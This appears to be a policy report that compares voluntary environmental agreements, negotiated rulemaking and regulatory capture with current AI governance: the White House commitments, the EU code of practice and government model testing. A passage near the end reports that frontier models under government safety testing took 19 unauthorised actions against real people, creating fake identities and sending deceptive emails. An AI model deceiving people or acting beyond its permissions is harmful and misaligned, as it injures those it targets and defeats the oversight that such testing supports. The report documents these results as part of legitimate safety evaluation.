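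These scores measure public evidence of action, not safety, and can mislead in both directions. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret gets zero, although secrecy may be sensible. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

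A larger problem is that the scores have no baseline. They cover what companies had disclosed by December 2024, and nobody scored the same companies in the same way before they signed. The study also left out companies that never signed. A company with a high score may therefore have changed its behaviour after signing, or it may already have been doing these things when the White House approached it.

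There are signs that the higher-scoring companies would have done better than the rest anyway. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, scored an average of 69 per cent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. The later group had only two months less to prepare, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices fitted the commitments better from the start. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also scored higher, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the rest. The forum publishes guidance that may have helped them, but its members are also among the richest companies in the field and have the most staff to write reports. Like the plants in Performance Track, they may also be companies that like to be seen taking part.

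All 16 companies had promised to share safety information with governments, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had public evidence that they had set up a way to share unpublished information. Both earned the point through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. In this case, a separate agreement between one company and one agency, with a defined task, did more than the common pledge. But two companies are a small sample, and they may have been the two most willing to cooperate anyway.

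Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company has to do and what would count as proof. They also recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done, making clear what they changed because of their promise. The 2024 scores could serve as a rough baseline for five of the six signatories to the 2026 accord, although much of what those companies do will have changed in the 21 months before they signed.

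### Which features went with real gains

Companies that made specific promises did better than those that made general ones. Danish companies had a list of improvements to make, and they saved energy. Climate Wise members chose their own steps, German cement makers worked under a loose declaration by their industry, and neither group did noticeably better than it would have anyway. Penalties probably helped in Denmark, but having something to lose is not enough by itself. British factories stood to lose a valuable tax discount, but their targets were easy, so they could keep it without much effort.

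Rewards did more to attract companies than to make each one try harder. Resources reports that programmes with large incentives and low barriers to entry enrolled nearly every eligible company, which raised the total saving even though each member contributed little. Coglianese and Nash's study of nearly 30 EPA programmes seems to show the opposite, since those with the greatest benefits had the fewest members. But EPA demanded most from companies where it offered most, and few thought the bargain worthwhile. EPA mainly had praise and lighter paperwork to offer, whereas a tax rebate is worth a lot of money to a factory.

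Reliable data also mattered, at least for finding out what had happened. Researchers could argue about 33/50 in detail because American law already made plants report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had joined. They had much less data on Performance Track, where members reported mostly on goals they chose themselves.

The newness of AI safety may also favour early action. Morgenstern and Pizer think voluntary programmes have the best chance of cheap and significant gains when a problem is new and few people have studied it, which describes AI safety better than energy efficiency. But they found no solid evidence that voluntary action produces fundamental improvements, and they would not rely on it where a government wants a major change in behaviour. Like the Danish agreements, the White House accord requires an outside check, but the company's own board judges whether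 the company has fixed the problems, and the company has no rebate to repay if it has not.

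## Does negotiating rules with industry make them better or faster?

EPA did not reliably finish negotiated rules faster than the ones it wrote alone, and opponents challenged the negotiated rules in court at least as often. People on the negotiating committees liked the process and learned a lot, but nobody has shown that the rules protected the public better. In the closest AI case, the European Union's code of practice, developers had special access to the drafters but no veto.

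### The American procedure

An American agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from the public and then issues a final version with its reasons. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 lets it negotiate first:

1. The agency decides whether the rule suits negotiation. It considers whether a balanced committee could represent the affected interests and would probably agree within a fixed time. It may hire a convener to interview the parties and advise it.
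2. It announces the committee in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone the rule would significantly affect can apply for a seat.
3. The committee, normally of no more than 25 people including agency staff, meets in public.
4. The members seek consensus, which means unanimity unless they unanimously choose a looser test.
5. If they succeed, the agency usually publishes their text as its proposed rule. The public then comments on it in the ordinary way, and the agency can still change it.

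Unanimity protects weaker members, but it lets one member stop an agreement. In student loan talks, a single representative of for-profit colleges blocked consensus on several issues, according to Brookings' *Federal student lending rules a window into negotiated rulemaking*. If negotiators can't agree, the agency can write the rule itself. The Education Department did this in 2018 after talks on loan relief for defrauded students failed, according to The Regulatory Review's *Negotiated Rulemaking and the Borrower Defense Regulation* (2018).

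Congress and several presidents encouraged agencies to negotiate rules, but few agencies did so often. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese 1997) found only 35 completed negotiated rules by the end of 1996, less than 0.1% of all federal rules. EPA had issued 12 of them, more than any other agency.

### Did negotiation save time?

Coglianese, who later studied Performance Track, compared those 12 rules with EPA's rules in general.

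| Measure | Negotiated EPA rules | EPA rules in general |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time | 777 days | 872 days |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |
| Petitions per court challenge | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Coglianese found an average saving of about three months across all 12 negotiated rules. An earlier study had put the saving at 11 months, but it covered only four of them. Even the three-month saving may come from how Coglianese measured it. He counted from the day EPA announced that it would form a committee, while the average for EPA rules in general counted from the day a rule entered EPA's internal tracking system. For the four rules in the earlier study, his method gave an average 131 days shorter than the internal records did. Adding 131 days to his average for all 12 gives 1,144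 days, slightly longer than the average for EPA rules in general.

Philip Harter, the lawyer who did most to develop negotiated rulemaking, disputed these figures, arguing that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. With those corrections, Harter put the time saved at about 32 per cent (Freeman and Langbein 2000, *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*).

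Two unusually slow rules raise Coglianese's average considerably. A rule protecting farmworkers from pesticides took 2,528 days, and one party left the talks. A rule on leaks from chemical plants took 1,823 days, partly because Congress amended the Clean Air Act and EPA then folded the rule into a much larger one. Excluding the farmworker rule lowers the average to 876 days, and excluding both lowers it to 781, about 30 per cent below the general average. Adding back the 131 days would narrow that gap to about 18 per cent.

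Leaving out the farmworker rule is hard to justify. An agency choosing whether to negotiate can't know that a party will leave, so failed talks belong in the average. Harter had a stronger case for leaving out the chemical rule, because Congress caused much of the delay. But new laws also delay ordinary rules, and Coglianese could not remove those delays from the general figure. Negotiation may have saved some time when it went well, but an agency could not count on saving time.

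The choice of rules should also have favoured negotiation, since the Act tells agencies to look for rules on which a committee is likely to agree. Coglianese notes in *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (2002) that EPA mostly negotiated what one of its own reports called "second-tier" rules. He also cites Steven Balla and John Wright, who found that negotiated rules took longer even though agencies had picked ones that were easier to settle quickly.

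Freeman and Langbein report some evidence that the negotiated rules were more complex, scoring an average of 4.1 against 2.5 for ordinary ones. But the score depended on how many issues and opposing sides participants could name. People who had spent months in negotiations would probably name more of them, even if the underlying problem was no more complicated.

### Did it prevent lawsuits?

Supporters also expected fewer lawsuits, because companies that had agreed to a rule would have little reason to sue over it. For years officials and scholars repeated that opponents challenged 80 per cent of EPA's rules in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by a former head of EPA and found no analysis behind it. He then checked court records and found that the true rate was much lower, and that negotiated rules were challenged more often than EPA's rules overall, as the table shows.

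Harter replied that none of the challenged rules matched what the committee had agreed. He attributed the lawsuits to EPA's departures from the consensus or to parts of the rules that the committee had not negotiated. Some cases support him. For example, an association of water suppliers sued over a testing method that it argued EPA had added after publishing the proposed rule.

Some negotiated agreements were still followed by lawsuits. An asbestos industry group signed a limited agreement on asbestos in schools, then sued because EPA had not defined a safe level of exposure. In the talks on wood furniture coatings, environmental groups worried that manufacturers might switch to other dangerous chemicals, so the committee agreed to list some as "of potential concern". Three chemical trade associations that had no seat on the committee sued over the list. The agreement itself caused this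 second lawsuit, because the negotiators had settled their dispute partly at the expense of companies that took no part in the talks.

In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) rejected all of Harter's criticisms and accused him of disregarding basic standards of empirical research. Coglianese was right that negotiation had not delivered the promised fall in lawsuits, but 12 negotiated rules are too few to show that it caused more lawsuits. If opponents normally challenge 35 per cent of significant rules, they would challenge six or more of the 12 by chance about one time in five. If negotiation had cut the rate to 20 per cent, as a Clinton administration review claimed, that many challenges would happen only about one time in fifty.

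### What the participants thought

Harter also argued that negotiated rules were better, whether or not they saved time or reduced lawsuits. The main evidence comes from Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein, who interviewed about 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations and about 50 in six ordinary rulemakings. Freeman and Langbein summarise the results and recommend that agencies negotiate more often, so Langbein was helping to interpret her own study.

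Participants in negotiations rated both the process and the final rule more highly than participants in ordinary rulemaking did. About 62 per cent of negotiators also said they had gained technical information, a better grasp of the issue or knowledge of other parties' positions, compared with 17 per cent of participants in ordinary rulemaking. Nearly a fifth of the participants in ordinary rulemaking, but none of the negotiators, said they had learned nothing new. This learning is an advantage because a regulator needs to know how a factory works before it can write a sensible rule for it.

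Influence was less equal. In the negotiations, 41 per cent of environmental representatives thought they had had little or no effect on the proposed rule, compared with 8 per cent of general business representatives. Large companies spent an average of $432,000 on research and information and environmental groups spent far less, but the differences were not statistically significant. No environmental representative reported having all the information they needed. Much of the bargaining took place outside the formal meetings, and more than nine in ten participants said at least some of the results of that outside bargaining ended up in the rule.

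Freeman and Langbein answer that ordinary rulemaking has the same problem. When asked whether anyone had too much influence, 48 per cent of negotiators said yes, as did 44 per cent of participants in ordinary rulemaking. This counts against the idea that negotiation made industry's advantage much worse. But the evidence rests on participants' perceptions, and a committee member may not know what the agency would have done without the negotiation.

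Satisfaction is also weak evidence of public benefit, because nobody measured whether the negotiated rules prevented more illness or removed more pollution for the money. The interviewers spoke to people who had taken part, not to everyone who would breathe the air or pay the costs. Participants who rated the rule one point higher for its benefits to their own organisation rated the process 0.3 points higher on average, on an 11-point scale. Negotiators remained more satisfied after the researchers allowed for this, so self-interest doesn't explain the whole difference. But a committee could still be very pleased with a rule that shifts costs onto people who aren't represented on it.

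The sample may also have been biased in favor of negotiation. Coglianese points out that seven of the eight negotiations had succeeded and that only six of the 101 people interviewed about them came from the one that failed. The researchers had dropped the contentious farmworker talks because they had trouble finding participants.

### Can an agency promise to follow the committee?

Companies have more reason to negotiate if the agency promises to accept the result. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered such a promise in *USA Group Loan Services, Incorporated v. Riley* (1996). Congress had required the Education Department to negotiate certain student-loan rules, including some that dealt with servicers, the companies that lenders and colleges hire to administer loans. A department official promised the servicers that the department would follow any consensus unless it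 had compelling reasons not to.

The servicers agreed among themselves that they should not be liable for their mistakes. The department rejected this and offered to cap their liability instead. After the servicers turned down the cap, the department issued a rule with neither immunity nor a cap, according to Casebriefs Co's *USA Group Loan Services, Inc. v. Riley*. The servicers sued, arguing that the department had negotiated in bad faith.

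They lost. Judge Richard Posner held that the Act did not make the official's promise enforceable. The Act only provided for consulting people before the ordinary procedure began. If the promise had been binding, the later public comments would have been pointless, because the department would already have had to give the industry what it wanted.

Posner also doubted that the official should have made the promise. He said it sounded like handing regulatory power to the regulated companies, and like final proof of the theory that industries capture their regulators. He was criticizing the promise and did not find that the companies had captured the department, which had imposed a stricter rule than they wanted. The decision leaves the agency free to change its mind after hearing from the public, but makes negotiation less attractive to companies, since they can make concessions and still not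 get the rule they negotiated.

### Europe's code of practice for AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, which began in September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, researchers and campaign groups. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. Unlike the members of an American committee, the participants did not have to reach consensus, so no company could block a clause by refusing to agree.

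Developers had closer contact with the drafters than most participants did. They attended the general meetings and had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave developers privileged access while civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak. The Commission had said from the start that it was holding the workshops because developers were the main companies the code was for, and it had promised to share minutes with the other participants.

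The Commission had good reason to consult developers closely, since they know the most about how their models work. But a campaigner who can only read the minutes can question a company's claim about cost or feasibility only after the chairs have heard it and perhaps accepted it.

The drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. One important change concerned the risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but the third moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. The final code names four risks that they must always assess:

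- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other dangers, but they have more discretion over whether to assess those risks fully. Campaigners blamed lobbying for the narrower list. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the chairs also heard from experts who wanted the code to focus on the most severe dangers.

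Even so, the EU's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any current American state law, according to CSIS. By contrast, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed in May 2024, are among the lightest frameworks CSIS compared. CSIS thinks they probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the preceding weeks. Industry helped shape both texts, so its involvement alone can't explain the difference. The EU had already passed a binding law and gave the drafting to independent experts. No such law backed the Seoul commitments, and none backs the White House accord, whose signatories plan to update their standards together.

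OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Because it did not sign, Meta has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaking the Act rather than the code, so they apply to Meta as well as to the companies that signed the code. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

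## When does a private bargain favour the company over the public?

A regulator is most likely to give away too much when it cannot check what companies tell it and has no deadline for its own side of the bargain. EPA was in that position in 2005, when it promised not to sue the owners of about 13,900 livestock farms while it worked out how to estimate their pollution. It abandoned that work in October 2026. Officials can also agree to a bad deal because they lack staff, follow political orders or misjudge, so a bad deal does not prove that the industry captured the regulator.

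### Four ways a bargain can go wrong

Wansley (2019) points out that firms look for rules that bring them extra profit, and they may capture a regulator to get them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because a licence or a standard can keep competitors out. A company has far more at stake in one rule than any citizen, so it spends more on influencing it. In the simplest form of capture, called capture by material interest, officials gain something themselves, such as a future job, a donation to their party or a bigger budget.

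An honest official can also end up favouring the company. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) warns that policymakers increasingly rely on industry for data and cooperation, and that skilled interest groups can exploit this reliance. If the only estimate of a filter's cost comes from the company that would have to buy it, the official may sincerely believe the filter is too expensive.

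Two other failures can happen even if the company hasn't captured the regulator. A deal can protect the public well enough and still give one company an unfair advantage over its competitors. Politicians can also take control of a regulator's technical work, which can hurt a company as easily as help it. Elected leaders are entitled to set the regulator's goals, but the public loses a check if they also decide what a test found or which companies have to pass it.

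Each failure leaves different traces, and critics often rely on the weaker kind of evidence.

| Failure | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by material interest | Officials who stand to gain from a company treat it more gently than colleagues who don't | An official later takes a job in the industry |
| Dependence on the company's information | The agency reaches a different decision once it has independent data | The company supplied the data |
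| Unfair advantage | Rivals ask for the same terms, the regulator refuses, and they lose sales or close | Rivals complain |
| Political control | Officials change or bury a finding on orders from above, with no new technical reason | The testers report to a political appointee |

Even the strong evidence has to be judged against what the regulator would otherwise have done. An official's promise to an industry may also come to nothing, as it did in the Riley case. Wansley notes that scholars disagree about the extent of the problem. Some nearly give up on regulation in the public interest, while others think the influence of interest groups is greatly exaggerated.

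### Can a public-interest group prevent capture?

The usual protections against regulatory capture also make it harder to negotiate. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) starts from this dilemma. If an inspector punishes every small breach and the company fights every charge, both spend a lot of money and problems get fixed slowly. They would do better if the inspector overlooked trivial breaches and the company fixed serious problems without a fight. That requires repeated dealings between them and some discretion for the inspector, but these same conditions make the inspector easier to capture or bribe. Governments can limit discretion, rotate staff or make one agency responsible for many industries, but each remedy also makes cooperation harder.

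One proposed solution is to add a public-interest group as a third party. The group has access to the same information as the regulator, takes part in the talks, and can act against the company if the regulator will not. A company seeking leniency then has to win over both the group and the regulator. An official tempted to go easy on the company also knows that someone outside the agency will find out.

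Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of regulatory capture are desirable. Suppose an inspector ignores a factory's late paperwork, and in return the factory replaces a leaking tank that no rule covers. The inspector has favoured the company, but the neighbours are safer. A group that insisted on enforcing every rule would block that exchange, so it matters which group gets a seat in the negotiations.

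The plan is weak because the company can capture the group too. It can fund the group, hire its staff, or offer it small victories that please its donors. Ayres and Braithwaite would let groups compete for the role, so that a rival can expose one that the company has captured. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they still underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups can exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Competition also requires more than one group with the money and skill to follow the talks.

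The environmental record supports the objection more than the hope, although it is not a full test because few groups had all the powers that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. In Project XL, the company organised the stakeholder group, which comes close to letting it choose its own watchdog. In EPA's negotiated rulemakings, environmental groups had seats, but none of their representatives reported having all the information they needed. A group negotiating over AI would have a harder time because it would need people who understand unreleased models, and a frontier developer could offer most of them much higher salaries. The developer would also have legitimate security reasons for limiting what the group could see.

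### When a waiver takes sales from a better firm

Blackman and Boyd showed that a waiver can leave society worse off even if it reduces a company's production costs and nobody has captured the regulator. In their model, a few firms share a market and one of them receives a waiver.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs the stronger firm 10 to make and the weaker firm 52. Each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given the other's output. A firm with unit cost *c* whose rival has unit cost *r* produces (100 − 2*c* + *r*) ÷ 3 units, as long as that is not negative. Its profit is the square of its output. Consumers' gain, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, is half the square of total output.

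A waiver saves whoever gets it 6 per unit:

| | No waiver | Weaker firm only | Stronger firm only | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger firm's output | 44 | 42 | 48 | 46 |
| Weaker firm's output | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Price | 54 | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| Stronger firm's profit | 1,936 | 1,764 | 2,304 | 2,116 |
| Weaker firm's profit | 4 | 36 | 0 | 16 |
| Consumers' gain | 1,058 | 1,152 | 1,152 | 1,250 |
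| Total welfare | 2,998 | 2,952 | 3,456 | 3,382 |

If only the weaker firm gets the waiver, consumers pay less, but total welfare falls by 46. The weaker firm takes over two units that its rival used to make for 10 each and makes them for 46 each, which wastes 72. But it saves 12 on the two units it was already making, and the two extra units the market now buys are worth 14 more than they cost. Economists call this "market stealing". With these assumptions, a small saving for the weaker firm reduces total welfare only if the stronger firm sells more than five times as much.

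Giving the waiver to the stronger firm raises welfare to 3,456 but drives its rival out, because the price falls to 52, the weaker firm's cost per unit. Consumers would pay the same price if the weaker firm received the waiver instead. But if the waiver later ended and the rival did not come back, the surviving firm would charge 55, more than the price before any deal, and the regulator would have only one company to negotiate with.

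Total welfare is 74 lower when both firms get the waiver than when only the stronger firm does, although giving it to both might seem fairer, keeps the rival in business and produces the lowest price. Krupnick and colleagues also point out that a company has less reason to pay for negotiating a deal if its competitors can then copy the terms for free.

These sums leave out pollution and transaction costs. A waiver for the weaker firm would still be worthwhile if it came with environmental improvements worth more than 46 plus the cost of negotiating. So the model gives a regulator reason to look at the whole market before signing, but not to refuse every waiver.

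Krupnick and colleagues also looked for real harm to competitors in Project XL but made little progress, partly because fewer than 20 projects were running when they surveyed it. XL mostly attracted large companies, so the danger of rescuing inefficient firms was probably smaller in practice than the danger of giving efficient ones a privilege that small competitors could not afford to seek.

### The farms that paid for a study

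The agreement with livestock farms began after EPA recognised in the late 1990s that it had no reliable way to tell which farms emitted enough pollution to need a permit. Large farms that confine animals release ammonia, hydrogen sulphide, dust and organic vapours from their barns and manure lagoons. No clean-air standard applies specifically to these farms, but any site needs a permit if its emissions reach a threshold, which ranges from 10 tons a year where the air is very bad to 250 tons where it is good.

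According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Eleven Years After Agreement, EPA Has Not Developed Reliable Emission Estimation Methods* (2017), representatives of pork, egg and other producers proposed a monitoring plan in 2002. More than two years of talks led to the Air Compliance Agreement of 2005. EPA signed 2,568 separate agreements on these common terms:

- Each owner paid up to $2,500 per farm for a two-year study of emissions.
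- Each owner paid a civil penalty of between $200 and $1,000, depending on the size and number of farms.
- Owners let researchers monitor their property if the study selected it.
- EPA would use the results to write methods for estimating emissions. Farms would then apply the methods and seek any permits they needed.
- Until then, EPA would not sue participants for civil violations of the Clean Air Act or of two laws on reporting hazardous releases. The protection would also end if EPA told participants that it could not develop the methods.

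The agreements covered more than 90 per cent of the country's largest animal farms. EPA expected to publish its first methods in 2009 and to see permits and pollution controls in place by 2010. But the farms' protection had no fixed end date, so any delay by EPA would prolong it.

The study cost about $15 million and ended in early 2010, roughly two years late. Researchers monitored 27 barns, lagoons and similar sites at 23 farms. EPA was supposed to use their data to produce up to 36 methods, one for each combination of pollutant and source. It published drafts of eight in 2012. The next year, EPA's Science Advisory Board concluded that the study had covered too few sites and advised EPA not to use the drafts for any farm outside the study.

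People commenting on the plan in 2005 had already warned EPA that so few sites could not represent farms with different buildings, climates and ways of handling manure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, raised a similar concern in 2008. The study's science adviser called the design a compromise between "compliance-minded EPA, budget-minded industry, and publication-minded universities". Nobody had worked out beforehand how much data a sound national method would need.

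Work then nearly stopped. The staff who knew most about the study had retired, and EPA reassigned others and stopped paying the contractor who analysed the data. By 2017 the farms had been protected from civil enforcement for more than six years longer than planned. Farms outside the agreement benefited too, because EPA put off answering 2009 and 2011 petitions for stricter rules until it had the methods.

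The amount of pollution the agreement allowed is hard to estimate. In a 2003 enforcement case, monitoring at two large egg farms had found 550 and 700 tons of particles a year, far above the 250-ton threshold. EPA could therefore measure emissions at a farm it suspected and act against it without a national method, and it gave up that power for the farms that signed. But the science adviser's later analysis suggested that pork and egg farms were unlikely to emit more than 250 tons a year of either coarse particles or organic vapours, so many of them may never have needed a permit in areas with good air. They were much more likely to release enough ammonia to have to report it. Congress and EPA have since removed that duty, and EPA now tells farmers that they need not report air emissions from animal waste under either reporting law.

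The Office of Inspector General recommended in 2017 that EPA decide which methods it could produce and end the farms' protection for the rest. EPA agreed and resumed work. EPA (2024) published another set of drafts, and NPPC (2025), the pork producers' national association, understood that an online calculator for farmers would follow. On 30 October 2026, EPA (2026) announced that it would not finish the methods because the data were "too old and too limited". It plans to notify participants and terminate the agreement.

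Two figures in that announcement are questionable. It dates the data to 2005–2007, the original schedule, although monitoring ended in 2010. AgriNews' *EPA brings closure to longtime air agreement uncertainty* (2026) repeats EPA's statement that about 2,600 farms are subject to the agreement, but that is close to the number of agreements, which covered more than five times as many farms.

Terminating the agreement should formally remove the farms' protection, but in practice they have little to fear. EPA still has no method for showing which of them need permits, and it assured farmers that they "will not need to worry about burdensome regulations". *EPA Pulls the Plug on Regulating Air Pollution* (Gustin, 2026) describes the decision as suspending work that would have let the agency enforce clean-air laws at factory farms. Pork and dairy associations welcomed the decision and complained,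 with some justification, that their members had waited two decades for an answer.

The agreement shows more clearly that EPA depended on the industry than that the industry had captured it. Producers paid for the data, and a non-profit set up by the industry managed the money and chose the science adviser. But university researchers did most of the monitoring, and EPA audited their work. The Office of Inspector General blamed the delay on thin data, unresolved scientific criticism and a shortage of EPA staff, not on interference by farmers. The 2026 decision to end the project looks more political. EPA had known about the weak data since 2013 and could have paid for better measurements, but it presented the decision as relief for farmers.

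If the protection had expired in 2010 whether or not EPA was ready, producers would have had a strong reason to push for usable methods, and EPA could have sued the worst polluters while the methods were being finished. The AI testing agreements offer developers no comparable immunity, but a law that protected AI companies from lawsuits until the government had finished its safety standards would repeat the mistake of setting no fixed end date.

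### Do the leading AI companies gain an unfair advantage?

Smaller AI developers already suspect that the largest ones are shaping rules for everyone. In early August 2026 the White House presented its voluntary, unpublished testing framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small and open-source developers fear the framework will steer customers towards "government-approved" models from the big companies.

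Much of the worry concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Nolan's sources, the framework seems to leave them out. Some developers think customers will therefore trust open models less, and even companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit one for review. Other observers think the exclusion will help companies that are trying to catch up, since they will face fewer obstacles.

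Either could be right, because the review can hurt a developer as well as help it. A developer may have to hand over its model for up to 30 days before release, with limits on its own employees' access. In the two-firm market, a burden on the leader would move sales to its weaker rival. A reputation for government approval would do the opposite, by making customers want the leader's product more. The framework also gives a list of "trusted partners" early access to the most powerful models. A company on that list could gain a head start that its competitors can't contest unless they know who is on it.

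So far this complaint is about what might happen, and Nolan names no small developer that has lost a customer or had a model refused. The evidence would be stronger if a bank or government department bought only reviewed models and a small company was refused a review on the same terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, fears that the framework is already becoming a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, Stigler's theory applies, because a licence is most valuable to a company when its rivals can't get one.

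### Who do the government's testers answer to?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with individual developers. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

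The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials who did not want to be named. Critics told the AP they worried that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

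The centre is poorly placed to resist pressure. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

None of this shows that anyone has changed a test result. An informal reporting line is weak evidence, and the White House could have an ordinary reason for wanting one, such as coordinating several agencies that deal with AI. It would be much more serious if the centre's testers found a dangerous flaw and officials told them to keep it out of their report. One practical check would be to compare the American results with the British institute's results on the same model. If the differences always favoured companies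 on good terms with the White House, they would be hard to explain innocently.

Political control would not necessarily benefit the AI industry as a whole. The administration that praised self-policing also used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. But political control would change developers' incentives, because a company that expects the White House to decide has reason to try to please the president rather than satisfy engineers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer sees some value in a competent tester. OpenAI may also want a government test that customers will trust.

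### Antitrust and safety talks between rivals

Antitrust law limits how far AI companies can settle safety questions among themselves. American law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

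Two cases against car manufacturers show why antitrust authorities are suspicious of companies cooperating on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of using a research-sharing agreement as cover for a conspiracy to delay pollution controls. The defendants settled without admitting to the conspiracy. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because, during technical talks, they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

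AI developers could do the same thing with safety at the regular meetings that the White House accord calls for. If one developer had a better monitoring system and agreed not to use it until the others were ready, the meeting would make the public less safe. An agreement to delay new models could raise a different legal problem, even if it made everyone safer, because it would restrict what customers could buy.

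Much useful cooperation is far less risky. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and warnings about a dangerous flaw in a model are similar. Discussing prices, customers or launch dates is much harder to defend.

Firm-by-firm agreements reduce antitrust risk, because developers that separately promise a regulator to meet a safety standard have not agreed anything with one another. This protection is not perfect. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW after they accepted tighter emission limits in a deal with California, which the Trump administration opposed. The department closed the case within months without taking action, but critics saw the investigation as political punishment. A clear law is safer for companies,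 because they don't need one another's agreement to obey it.

### Do regulators need the developers' knowledge?

Frontier developers can fairly reply that a regulator has to work closely with them because nobody else knows enough. They have the unreleased models, the training records and many of the people who understand both. Officials who keep their distance to avoid capture might write expensive and useless rules. Regulators of refineries and chip factories faced the same problem, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to protect cooperation rather than abolish it.

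But a regulator can use a company's knowledge without letting the company decide what to measure or what counts as a good result. It can also produce its own knowledge once it has access. Nolan reports that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails, among other things. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the tests don't show how often customers would see such behaviour. Even so, the results suggest that government specialists can learn important things about a model they did not build.

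Those specialists cost money, and access is of little use without them. After 2013, EPA had several years of emissions data from the farms but almost nobody to work on it.

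## What did publishing the terms and the results achieve?

The evidence for public reporting is among the strongest for any tool in the environmental record. Large water suppliers in Massachusetts broke drinking-water rules at least 30 per cent less often once they had to mail their results to customers. Intel's reports under Project XL were unusually open, although they left out the amounts of individual toxic chemicals. AI agreements are much less open. The White House refuses to release even the terms of its testing framework, and state incident-reporting laws do not cover most of the failures that have happened.

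### Terms, results and reasons

A regulator can publish the terms of a deal, its own reasons for agreeing, and the company's results under the deal. Each is useful to different people.

| What is public | Who can use it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Neighbours, competitors, legislators | To tell whether the company has broken its promise, or to ask for the same treatment |
| Results | Customers, investors, journalists, researchers | To compare companies and put pressure on the worst |
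| Reasons | Courts, campaigners, later regulators | To check whether officials asked for enough and treated similar companies alike |

Publishing both the terms and the results can still mislead readers. Intel's emissions were so far below its caps that the deal looked like a great success. Readers can tell how little the cap on solvent vapours required only from EPA's reasoning, which included an estimate of what an ordinary permit would have allowed.

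### What Intel put online

Intel sent regulators quarterly and annual reports in place of the separate routine reports that federal, state and local rules required. According to EPA, the regulators and the residents on the project's stakeholder team helped design the format. Intel put the reports on a website, along with minutes of public meetings, public comments and the replies to them. The stakeholder team met every quarter to review the figures. EPA counted ten quarterly reports by autumn 1999, all on schedule.

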